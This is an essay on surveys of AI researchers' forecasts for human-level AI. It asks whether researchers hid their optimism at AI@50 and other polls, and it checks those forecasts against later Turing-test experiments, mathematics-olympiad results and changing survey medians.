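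## Do the polls show that researchers were holding back?

Differences in respondents, wording and format could explain the whole gap between AI@50 and AGI-09, even if nobody hid their opinion. But the modesty norm may have led some of the 100 people at Dartmouth who answered "more than 50 years" or "never" to hide that they expected human-level machines sooner.

Testing this requires separating what a researcher believes, what she says in public and what she thinks her colleagues would punish. She might believe that human-level AI will probably exist by 2040 but tell a journalist that nobody can know, because she expects a funding panel to laugh at the date. A forecasting poll measures her belief at most, and only if she answers honestly. None of the published questions from these polls was about colleagues' reactions, so evidence of a norm against giving such dates has to come from comparing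 answers that people gave under different conditions.

### Three explanations of the Dartmouth vote

The simplest explanation is that most of the audience sincerely thought human-level AI was far off or impossible, and would have said so to a friend, to a journalist or in a keypad poll.

If researchers were holding back, many of them expected human-level AI sooner but had learned not to say so publicly. They should then have given earlier dates in private than in public.

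The audience would have been skeptical, even with everyone answering honestly, if the researchers who expected human-level AI soon had left academic AI for companies and independent institutes or had never entered it.

| Explanation | Private answers at a mainstream event | Public statements by the same people | Answers at an AGI event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere doubt | Doubtful | Equally doubtful | No clear prediction |
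| Concealment | Bolder than their public statements | Doubtful | Bold, if optimism is safe there |
| Sorting | Doubtful | Equally doubtful | Bold, even by name |

Sincere doubt and sorting predict the same behaviour at Dartmouth and differ only in how they explain the audience's doubt. A norm can therefore be strong even if nobody in the room is hiding their views, because if departments turn away applicants who talk about building a general intelligence, their staff will eventually all be sincere sceptics.

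### How private was the vote?

Concealment is easiest to detect when people can answer without their colleagues knowing what they said. Müller and Bostrom state whether the AGI-09 and Winter Intelligence forms were anonymous, but they say only that the AI@50 audience used "a wireless voting device", so it is unclear whether the organisers could have traced votes. Such systems can tell the keypads apart, so anyone who records who took which keypad can match answers to names.

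Privacy from colleagues matters more here, and the keypads provided it. People a few rows away couldn't see a button press, although the person in the next seat might. If concealment had been common and the keypads removed the main reason for it, many people should have given bold answers, but only 23 of 123 chose a date up to 2056.

If half the audience had secretly expected human-level AI by then, 39 of those roughly 62 optimists would have had to answer falsely on a private device, with little to gain from it. The question also received 123 votes, more than either of the two published questions about the brain. If there had been a norm against discussing human-level AI, people should have been more likely to skip this question than the others.

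### What keypads change

In *Benefits of Electronic Audience Response Systems on Student Participation, Learning, and Emotion*, the psychologists Stowell and Nelson compared keypads with raised hands in the classroom. They used TurningPoint, the same system the Dartmouth organisers had borrowed. They gave a half-hour lecture on the nervous system to four groups of undergraduates, 140 in all. Three groups answered seven multiple-choice review questions during the lecture, one by raising hands, one by holding up printed cards and one by pressing keypads.

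| Method | Students who answered | Correct answers during the lecture | Correct answers on a quiz afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised hands | 76% | 98% | 60% |
| Printed cards | 97% | 92% | 52% |
| Keypads | 100% | 82% | 60% |

During the lecture, the students who raised their hands seemed to know much more than the keypad users. The gap was widest on the hardest question, which 88 per cent of the hand-raisers and 66 per cent of the keypad users got right. But the two groups did equally well on the quiz. On video, students waited until enough others had raised their hands before raising their own. Stowell and Nelson conclude that the students conformed to the group.

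Silence may explain the hand-raising result as much as conformity does. Only 76 per cent of the hand-raising group answered a typical question, so the 98 per cent who were correct must be a share of those who answered. About 74 per cent of the whole group were visibly correct, a smaller share than in the keypad group. If unsure students kept their hands down, nearly every raised hand would be correct even if nobody copied anyone else. A norm in academic AI could likewise make optimists agree with the sceptics or make them say nothing.

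The review questions had correct answers that students could know, whereas nobody in 2006 could know the date of human-level AI. Stowell, Oldham and Bennett (2010) came closer to the Dartmouth poll in *Using Student Response Systems ('Clickers') to Combat Conformity and Shyness*, asking 128 psychology students for their opinions on 50 controversial questions. Answers varied more when students used keypads than when they raised their hands, which suggests that they found it easier to disagree with the group when nobody could see them do it.

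Levy, Yardley and Zeckhauser, in *Getting an Honest Answer*, compared answering by keypad with raising hands in 22 groups totaling more than 1,100 people. They divided each group in half and showed it questions with two possible answers. One half answered by keypad, then the other half raised their hands, and the halves swapped methods for the next question. Of the 61 questions, 27 were on sensitive topics with no single right answer, such as whether people would reveal a mechanical fault in a car they were selling.

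When people raised their hands, the shares were closer to 0 or 100 per cent, because people tended to join the majority. Levy and colleagues suggest that people do this because they learn from others' answers and want to avoid the embarrassment of standing alone. In seven of the groups people had chosen their own seats, so like-minded friends may have sat together. That could make the two halves differ, but it wouldn't consistently favour the majority when people raised their hands.

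If AI researchers behave like these groups, a show of hands at Dartmouth would have made the sceptical majority look even larger than 81 per cent. The keypads let people vote about as privately as is possible at a conference, and few gave optimistic answers.

However, anonymous keypads remove only the pressure people feel while voting. A researcher who has left human-level AI out of grant proposals for twenty years may have come to believe that the subject deserves to be left out. Her doubt would be sincere but still partly a product of the norm, and in an anonymous vote it would look the same as that of a colleague who reached the same view by studying the technical problems.

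### "Never" is a confident answer

A norm against making predictions should lead people to make fewer of them, but "never" is a very strong prediction. It is wrong if the machine arrives in any century, while an answer of "more than 50 years" given in 2006 is wrong only if the machine arrives by 2056.

None of the three published questions from AI@50 offered "I don't know" as an answer. A cautious voter had to skip the question or pick the least committal answer, which was surely "more than 50 years". But "never" received just as many votes, 50 of the 123.

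A secret optimist had little reason to answer "never", because "more than 50 years" was just as safe and much closer to what she believed. This holds even if the norm applied only to optimists. People remembered the founders' failed promises, whereas a researcher who said that machines would never think risked little. That would explain why people felt free to answer "never", but not why an optimist would choose it.

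The "never" votes are therefore the hardest to explain as concealment. Some may have been objections to the idea of a conscious machine, as Muehlhauser suspected, but those would be sincere too. For optimists to make up half the audience, 39 people would have had to hide their view. If none of the 50 "never" voters did so, all 39 must have been among the 50 people who chose "more than 50 years". That is possible, but it would mean that nearly four in five of that group answered falsely.

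### Bold answers given by name

The AGI-09 participants gave early dates on forms that were not anonymous, which suggests that researchers were not concealing their optimism everywhere. The early dates could reflect sorting, with optimists more likely to work on AGI. Goertzel and colleagues describe the Dartmouth voters as mostly not working on AGI, which also fits this explanation. But the people who might see the AGI-09 forms were themselves trying to build AGI and were unlikely to punish optimism, so the early dates are also consistent with researchers hiding their optimism except among people who shared it.

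At such a conference, researchers may even have felt pressure to be optimistic instead. The anonymous respondents at Winter Intelligence gave a median date of 2050, ten years later than at AGI-09, although Müller and Bostrom report "significant overlap" between the two groups. Perhaps people felt freer to express doubt anonymously. But the Winter Intelligence survey also set a higher standard than the Turing test, and that alone could explain the ten-year difference.

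Kruel also published his interviewees' names, and their median date was the earliest of the period. If the modesty norm affected these interviews, it probably did more to make experts withhold dates than to change the dates they gave. Fourteen experts did not give all three dates, though most people leave questions blank for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time.

Public predictions in general put human-level AI somewhat earlier than survey answers do, by less than a decade according to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*. This suggests that researchers weren't holding back, because if they usually hid their optimism in public, their public dates should have been later than their survey answers.

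People with bold views are more likely to volunteer them, as Muehlhauser notes in his article for MIRI, and the effect could be large. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI in 2040 and the other 70 expect it in 2090. Half of the 30 keep quiet because they fear their colleagues' reaction, and the other 15 speak out. Only five of the 70 make a public prediction, because such a distant date attracts little attention. Three-quarters of the public predictions would then be for 2040, even though only 30% of the researchers expect human-level AI that early and half of those are holding back.

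The median public prediction is then 2040, fifty years earlier than the median of 2090 from an honest survey of all 100, even though half of the optimists hide their views. The difference AI Impacts estimates therefore makes it unlikely that almost every optimist was silent, but it is compatible with many of them staying silent.

Sceptics sometimes spoke up too. In a recorded conversation in 2009, an interviewer proposed a time scale of one to ten decades for machines smarter than people. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, said he thought "a few thousand years" was more reasonable.

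The AI association AAAI also published a sceptical view that year. Its president, Eric Horvitz, had set up a panel in 2008 on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, shortly before AGI-09. The panel's interim report that August described overall scepticism among the members about both an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, and a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The members still thought it worthwhile to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

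These events are more extreme than the arrival of human-level AI, and the report gave no dates or vote totals. But it showed what prominent researchers were willing to say together in public, which broadly matched what the Dartmouth audience had said in private three years earlier. Sincere doubt and sorting would both produce this match. Because the two groups were different, however, the match doesn't prove that any individual said the same thing in both settings.

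### Michie's poll of 1972

Michie's poll is useful because it took place before the first AI winter and before the modesty norm was firmly established. Michie, who directed a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, first used the questionnaire in June 1972, at a small conference on the social effects of machine intelligence held at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found in the conference archives that Michie gave each participant two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. Michie then sent it to the 67 computer scientists, who worked in or near the field. AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, calls it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, but Powell's account leaves little doubt that he did.

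Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) printed the expected dates only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom give the figures as percentages, but these add up to only 62%.

| Years until a computer shows intelligence at adult human level | Figure given by Müller and Bostrom | Share of answers if the figures are numbers of people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
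| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |
| Total | 62 | 100% |

The figures are probably numbers of people, which would mean that only five of the 67 answers are missing. If they were percentages of all 67, about 25 people would have skipped the main question. No whole number of people out of 67 rounds to 17 per cent either, since 11 people are 16 per cent and 12 are 18. Someone may have misread the graph slightly, so this is not certain. AI Impacts describes the answers as roughly divided between 20, 50 and more than 50 years, which fits both readings. It also points to a table in Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, that appears to report the same poll.

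If the figures are counts, as they probably are, 37 of 62 people (60 per cent) expected human-level AI within about fifty years, compared with 19 per cent at AI@50. Even if they are percentages, the share was 37 per cent, nearly twice that at AI@50. The published results include no "never" category, so some of the 25 people counted as expecting it to take more than fifty years may have thought it impossible, but that wouldn't change the number who gave earlier dates.

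The respondents of 1972 were closer in optimism to the AGI-09 participants than to the Dartmouth audience. In 1972, pollsters could apparently find such optimism among computer scientists in and around the field, without going to a separate conference.

All three explanations could account for the later fall. Researchers who had expected success within 20 years saw 1992 pass without it, which gave them good reason to move their dates back. Others may have kept their dates but stopped mentioning them, or left the field.

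Departures alone can hardly explain the fall in optimism. Of 100 researchers with the views of 1972, 60 would expect success within fifty years and 40 would not. For the optimists to make up only 19 per cent of those who stayed, about 51 of the 60 would have to leave, which is half the field. The AGI conferences, which drew 111 participants in 2012, were far too small to have taken in half of all AI researchers. Some researchers would also have had to change their minds, or many new people who had never been optimistic would have had to join the field.

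Insiders can also be sincerely too doubtful about a goal they are free to discuss. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion, which happened in 1997. According to MIRI, 28 of the 43 people gave a later year, 11 of them 2010 or after, and one said "never". Chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades when he asked.

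There is some evidence that researchers were holding back in 1972, though it comes from archives and not from the poll. At Villa Serbelloni, McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate" about the social effects of machine intelligence. Yet the participants discussed the risks in detail, including people losing freedom as machines took over decisions, political leaders using AI for control, and "international cut-throat competition". Powell argues that calling it too early was disingenuous and stemmed partly from threats to the researchers' funding.

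Her argument is about whether researchers would accept responsibility for the consequences of their work, not whether they hid their forecasts. In early 1973, Michie published forecasts in *Nature*, along with answers to a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Fear for funding evidently did not keep these subjects out of print.

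### The missing question

The polls did not measure what respondents thought their colleagues believed. Measuring this would have helped to detect pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately doubt a view but think the others hold it. They keep quiet about their doubts, which makes the view look more popular than it is.

The Dartmouth vote makes pluralistic ignorance in this strict sense unlikely, because most of the audience chose the sceptical answers in private. People may still have overestimated one another's scepticism. The organisers could have checked by asking people what share of the audience they thought had chosen a date within fifty years. The true share was 19 per cent. A typical guess of 5 per cent would have shown that they did, and some optimists may then have kept quiet for no good reason. A typical guess near 19 per cent would have shown that people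 judged one another's views accurately.

To learn what people expected to suffer for speaking out, the organisers would also have had to ask about consequences, such as whether a young researcher who publicly predicted human-level AI within 25 years would find it harder to get a job.

The most direct test of concealment is to ask the same people both privately and by name. Splitting the audience at random, as Levy and colleagues did with some of their groups, is safer because people asked twice may want to appear consistent. The AI@50 organisers could have had 61 people vote by keypad and 62 by raising their hands. If 12 in the keypad group and 3 in the other had chosen a date within fifty years, that would have been fairly good evidence of concealment, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about one time in ninety. A gap of 12 to 7 would arise by chance roughly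 one time in seven, so a single conference could have detected strong concealment but might easily have missed a mild case.

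## How do the answers look in late 2026?

Twenty years have passed since AI@50 and seventeen since AGI-09, long enough to check a few of the answers.

### Which answers can be checked?

The six people at Dartmouth who chose "within 10 years" were wrong, because nobody had built a machine that simulated every aspect of human intelligence by July 2016. The fifty who said "more than 50 years" will be wrong if such a machine appears by 2056. The fifty who said "never" will be wrong if one ever appears, but no amount of time without one can prove them right.

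Probabilities are harder to check. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The typical AGI-09 participant gave a 50 per cent chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. That estimate will score 0.5² = 0.25 whether or not a machine passes by then, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. A single event therefore can't show whether a 50 per cent estimate was good.

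The 10 per cent date is slightly more informative. Its median for the Turing test was 2020, and no program had convincingly passed by then, so the score is 0.01. That is a good score, but someone who thought machines could never pass would have scored a perfect 0.

The AGI-09 survey can't show whether events given a 50 per cent chance happened about half the time. That would require estimates for many different events, but all 21 participants gave dates for the same four milestones. This leaves only four outcomes, and they are closely related.

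### Has a machine passed the Turing test?

In Turing's original game, a man pretends to be a woman, and an interrogator tries to work out which of two hidden players is the woman. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. People often quote a different standard, that the interrogator should be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that those figures come from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

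The best-known modern attempt at the Turing test is by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who first circulated their results in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), counts a machine as passing if judges pick it as the human at least half the time. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at once, then said after five minutes which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, some of them San Diego undergraduates and the rest recruited online.

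Some of the machines received a "persona" prompt, written instructions to play a human character with a particular way of talking. The rates below come from *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study.

| System | Persona prompt | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
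| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person almost three times out of four, more than the half expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. Even without a persona, judges identified the person in only 64 per cent of games, which met the standard in Turing's prediction about 25 years later than he expected.

According to Bergen, the models won by making mistakes as a human would rather than by displaying knowledge. Several AGI-09 respondents had foreseen the need to fake human weaknesses, though one doubted that anyone would pay for it. It cost very little, because a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing needed only some instructions to do this.

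The result for ELIZA is a reason for caution. In nearly a quarter of its games, judges decided that this simple program from the 1960s was the human and the person was the machine, so their questions can't have been very searching. The students did slightly better than the online judges, possibly because they could ask one another about campus life.

Critics mostly object to how short such games are. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that the two-minute chats in the online game *Human or Not?* are too short to expose a machine's weaknesses in long-term coherence and abstract reasoning. Jones and Bergen's five-minute games were only slightly longer. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) reports a game with no time limit in which only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, which Temtsin suggests may explain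 machines' earlier successes.

Jones and Bergen ran a separate replication with fifteen-minute games, and according to UC San Diego the models could still pass. In a Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle with everyday Finnish. They had the model write its own persona prompt so that its performance would depend less on the researchers' skill. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided.

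This is the closest test so far to the "one hour version" that the AGI-09 surveyors recommended to participants who asked, but it has two weaknesses. First, it was so small that even if judges who made up their minds were really right two-thirds of the time, a result this close to even would still be just within the usual margin of error. Second, the conversations were short even though the games were long. Every participant had to judge and respond at the same time, and judges asked an average of only five questions.

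The judges often took slang, missing commas and colloquial word forms as signs of a person, and when they relied on these cues they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about memories and feelings, or probed the known limits of language models. A panel trained to ignore slang might therefore have identified the machine more often, which was roughly the AGI-09 blogger's point about expert judges.

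Machines did much worse when they had to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took real speakers for human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. No machine exceeded 38 per cent in English or 37 per cent in Chinese. Turing's game used typed messages, so this doesn't invalidate the other results. But Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel described their milestone as "carrying on a conversation well enough to pass as a human", which could include a telephone call.

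If five minutes of typed conversation is enough for the Turing test, a machine passed in 2025, fifteen years before the AGI-09 median. The typical participant gave a 10 per cent chance of success by 2020 and 50 per cent by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 20 per cent by 2025, so a pass by then was not very surprising. The nine of the 21 participants who expected a pass within about twenty years look most accurate so far, along with Kurzweil, who in 2006 implied a date of about 2031. If the standard is an hour of expert questioning, there isn't enough evidence to say whether a machine has passed.

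### Schoolwork, science and superhuman ability

The AGI-09 participants expected machines to reach the schoolwork milestone around 2030. AI Impacts describes this milestone as passing an online third-grade test, which is easier to score than the version in the surveyors' own summary, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians, and the contest's own coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, but it had arranged the marking itself, using former medallists. Although the Olympiad is a different kind of test, such systems can almost certainly handle the written schoolwork of a nine-year-old.

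If the milestone covers only academic problems such as mathematics, the AGI-09 participants' median estimate was a few years too late. But as one respondent had warned, solving those is not the same as solving problems as well as a nine-year-old, who also ties shoelaces, settles quarrels and finds lost toys. A mathematics score is little evidence that AI systems can match that range.

The surveyors asked when AI would do scientific work of Nobel quality, and the median answer was 2045. Half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. People chose the problem and designed the program, so AlphaFold doesn't meet the milestone if a machine has to do the scientist's whole job. If a decisive contribution to prize-winning science is enough, AlphaFold met it more than twenty years early.

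When a developer claims that its system has made a discovery, outsiders need to know whether the result is correct and how much of the work the system did. They can check results most quickly in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a formally written proof almost immediately, though the proof doesn't show who had the idea. Confirming a biological discovery may take years of laboratory work. There is no Nobel prize in mathematics, however, so "Nobel quality" has no official meaning there. Prize committees also often wait decades, so a machine could do prize-winning work in 2027 and the prize might come only after 2045.

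The last milestone, superhuman intelligence, also had a median of 2045. Bergen says that AI can already answer many questions "faster and more accurately than people can". The participants must have meant more than superiority at some tasks, because machines had beaten the world chess champion twelve years before the survey, but how much more is disputed. Someone who requires machines to surpass people in general can point to the speech experiment or any other task at which machines still do worse. Someone who cares about overall usefulness may consider such gaps unimportant.

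Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, raised a related difficulty in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015). He argues that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many others. If so, there may never be a period in which machines are simply equal to people. The AGI-09 participants agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as another milestone, but if it is defined loosely, it could come before AI reaches human level at everything.

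| AGI-09 milestone | Median date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2030 | Machines manage written schoolwork; a child's general problem-solving remains in dispute |
| Turing test | 2040 | Machines pass short typed versions; evidence for long versions is thin, and spoken machines do badly |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | The answer depends on how much of the work the machine must do itself |
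| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 | Machines surpass people at many tasks; whether that is enough remains in dispute |

### The Dartmouth bins

At AI@50, most of the answers about simulating human intelligence haven't come due.

| Answer in 2006 | Votes | Years covered | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | To 2016 | Wrong |
| Between 11 and 25 years | 3 | 2017 to 2031 | Open |
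| Between 26 and 50 years | 14 | 2032 to 2056 | Open |
| More than 50 years | 50 | After 2056 | Open |
| Never | 50 | None | Open, and impossible to confirm |

Only six of the 123 voters have definitely been proved wrong. The three who chose the second bin looked eccentric at the time, but their forecast still has almost five years to come true. By contrast, every time limit in Michie's 1972 poll has now passed. In 2013, MIRI published Muehlhauser's comment that the most common answer to that poll, "more than 50 years", would prove correct if human-level AI had not arrived by 2023.

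The questions about the brain also offered early dates as answers. Sixteen people thought that we already understood its mental steps well enough to simulate human thought, or would by 2016, and twelve thought the same about its architecture. They were probably wrong. Muehlhauser noted in 2015 that estimates of how much computation the brain performs still differed by many orders of magnitude. It is hard to be certain, though, because building a simulation is the only sure way to show that we understand the brain well enough to do so.

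People may never agree on an answer to the main question because of the words "every other aspect of human intelligence", since there is no complete list of aspects. If machines mastered everything on one person's list, a sceptic could add humour, wisdom or moral judgement. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier experiment with rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. One voter might call that a missing aspect of intelligence, while another might put it down to the lack of a body. If consciousness is on the list, no agreed experiment could show that a machine has it.

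In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whose comparison of experts and outsiders later needed correcting, recommend extracting the part of such predictions that concerns behaviour, because only behaviour can prove a prediction wrong. Their example is the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer following formal rules would lack consciousness. A machine that behaved exactly like a human would not refute it. But someone who finds the argument convincing would probably also expect a machine modelled on a human brain to seem conscious sooner than one built from advanced algorithms, and that can be tested. Armstrong and Sotala admit that the people who made the predictions may reject the extracted version.

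One could treat the Dartmouth vote in the same way and replace "every aspect" with a list of jobs. The list could be as exact as Muehlhauser's, which requires a machine to handle 95 per cent of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics at least as well as the median paid worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. People could still argue about individual jobs, but those arguments could be settled. However, a Dartmouth voter who said "never" because he thought machines can't be conscious made no claim about jobs, so scoring his vote against the list would attribute to him an opinion he never gave.

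### How researchers' forecasts have moved

Researchers' later forecasts show whether the profession still agrees with the Dartmouth majority, though not who was right in 2006. In surveys of published AI researchers, the forecasts have mostly moved to earlier dates. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50 per cent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. It was 2042 in another survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

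The forecasts did not move steadily. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a 2019 survey found little overall change since 2016, but researchers who answered both surveys moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076. New respondents can't explain that shift, because it compares answers from the same people.

Muehlhauser had noticed something similar in older forecasts, where by 2015 the median seemed to have moved later by about one year per calendar year, always staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suggested that people who don't really know when a technology will arrive choose a date in that range because less than 10 years seems too soon and more than 50 seems overconfident. The 2042 date also fits the range, so it could be another such guess. But the expected wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the December 2024 survey, a much bigger drop than the roughly eight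 years between them would explain. Respondents seem to have been reacting to something, most likely the progress of language models.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reported a later date in June 2026. The median expert on its panel gave 2050, on the condition that the technology arrives before 2100. Without that condition, the date would be later. For example, if an expert gives an 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, an even chance of arrival by 2050, her overall chance of arrival by 2050 is only 40 per cent. The unconditional gap from the 2042 date is therefore more than eight years, although different definitions could account for part of it.

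The 2042 date is nearly the same as the median of 2040 that AGI conference participants gave in 2012. In that respect, mainstream researchers now hold a view that once belonged mainly to enthusiasts. They still hold the Dartmouth view in part, because when they were asked about occupations instead of tasks in the 2023 survey, the date was 2116.

### Do insiders forecast well when the outcome is known?

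David Levy's 1989 chess poll is one of the few in which a similar audience forecast something that has since happened. Levy asked when a program would beat the human world champion, and a program did so in 1997.

| Answer in 1989 | People |
|---|---|
| 1992 to 1995 | 13 |
| 1997 | 1 |
| 1998 to 2009 | 17 |
| 2010 to 2056 | 11 |
| Never | 1 |

The median is the 22nd of the 43 answers, which falls between 1998 and 2009. It was therefore one to twelve years too late for an event eight years away. The participants built chess programs, and their field had a clear measure of strength and two decades of regular improvement. MIRI contrasts them with forecasters such as Kurzweil, who extended the trend and came very close to 1997. The participants of the Winter Intelligence conference did somewhat better with Watson, making it a mild favourite, but that match was only weeks away.

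Muehlhauser cites a large review by Mullins of past technology forecasts, which found that extending quantitative trends was typically more accurate than expert judgement. For human-level AI, however, nobody knows which trend to extend. Computing power is easy to measure, but most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck.

Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research showing that experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, which they can break into parts and analyse objectively. Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, someone who predicts the date of human-level AI faces a unique event and will probably get no feedback during her career. The only clear point Armstrong and Sotala found in the predictors' favour was that everyone expects and allows for errors.

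They also distinguish "grind", progress through hard work and money, from "insight", progress that depends on new ideas. People can estimate grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Insight is much harder to predict. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that they would probably all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a third problem solved. MIRI recounts that the third problem was solved within a few years and Fermat's theorem was proved in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when the article appeared in 2013. Many AGI-09 participants believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs, which would make their own dates predictions of insight, the less reliable kind.

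Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The dates were often fifty years apart, so many must be wrong. They found little support for the popular theory that researchers predict AI for the end of their own lives, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check named a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. They reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 earlier predictions that had already failed.

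The comparison with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. Grace found that 62 predictions carried the label "expert authority", the same as the number of experts the paper claimed to have compared. Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems, counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Because the groups were mixed in this way, their similar predictions are unsurprising.

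The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than outsiders, but it doesn't show that they predict better. It also doesn't affect the psychological argument, which never depended on the spreadsheet. The tendency to place human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead also survives, because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Across both groups, 34 of the 95 predictions (36 per cent) fall in that range.

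AI Impacts is less pessimistic. Experts can predict the outcomes of chemical reactions and the movements of planets, so their often poor forecasting in other areas doesn't settle how well they will predict AI. Wide disagreement proves that many individuals are wrong, but the middle of their answers may still be informative. But AI Impacts also estimated that choosing respondents from an optimistic group makes the median date about two decades too early. Correcting the AGI-09 survey for this would have moved its median date for passing the Turing test from 2040 to about 2060. If the typed five-minute version of the test counts, the correction would have made the forecast less accurate.
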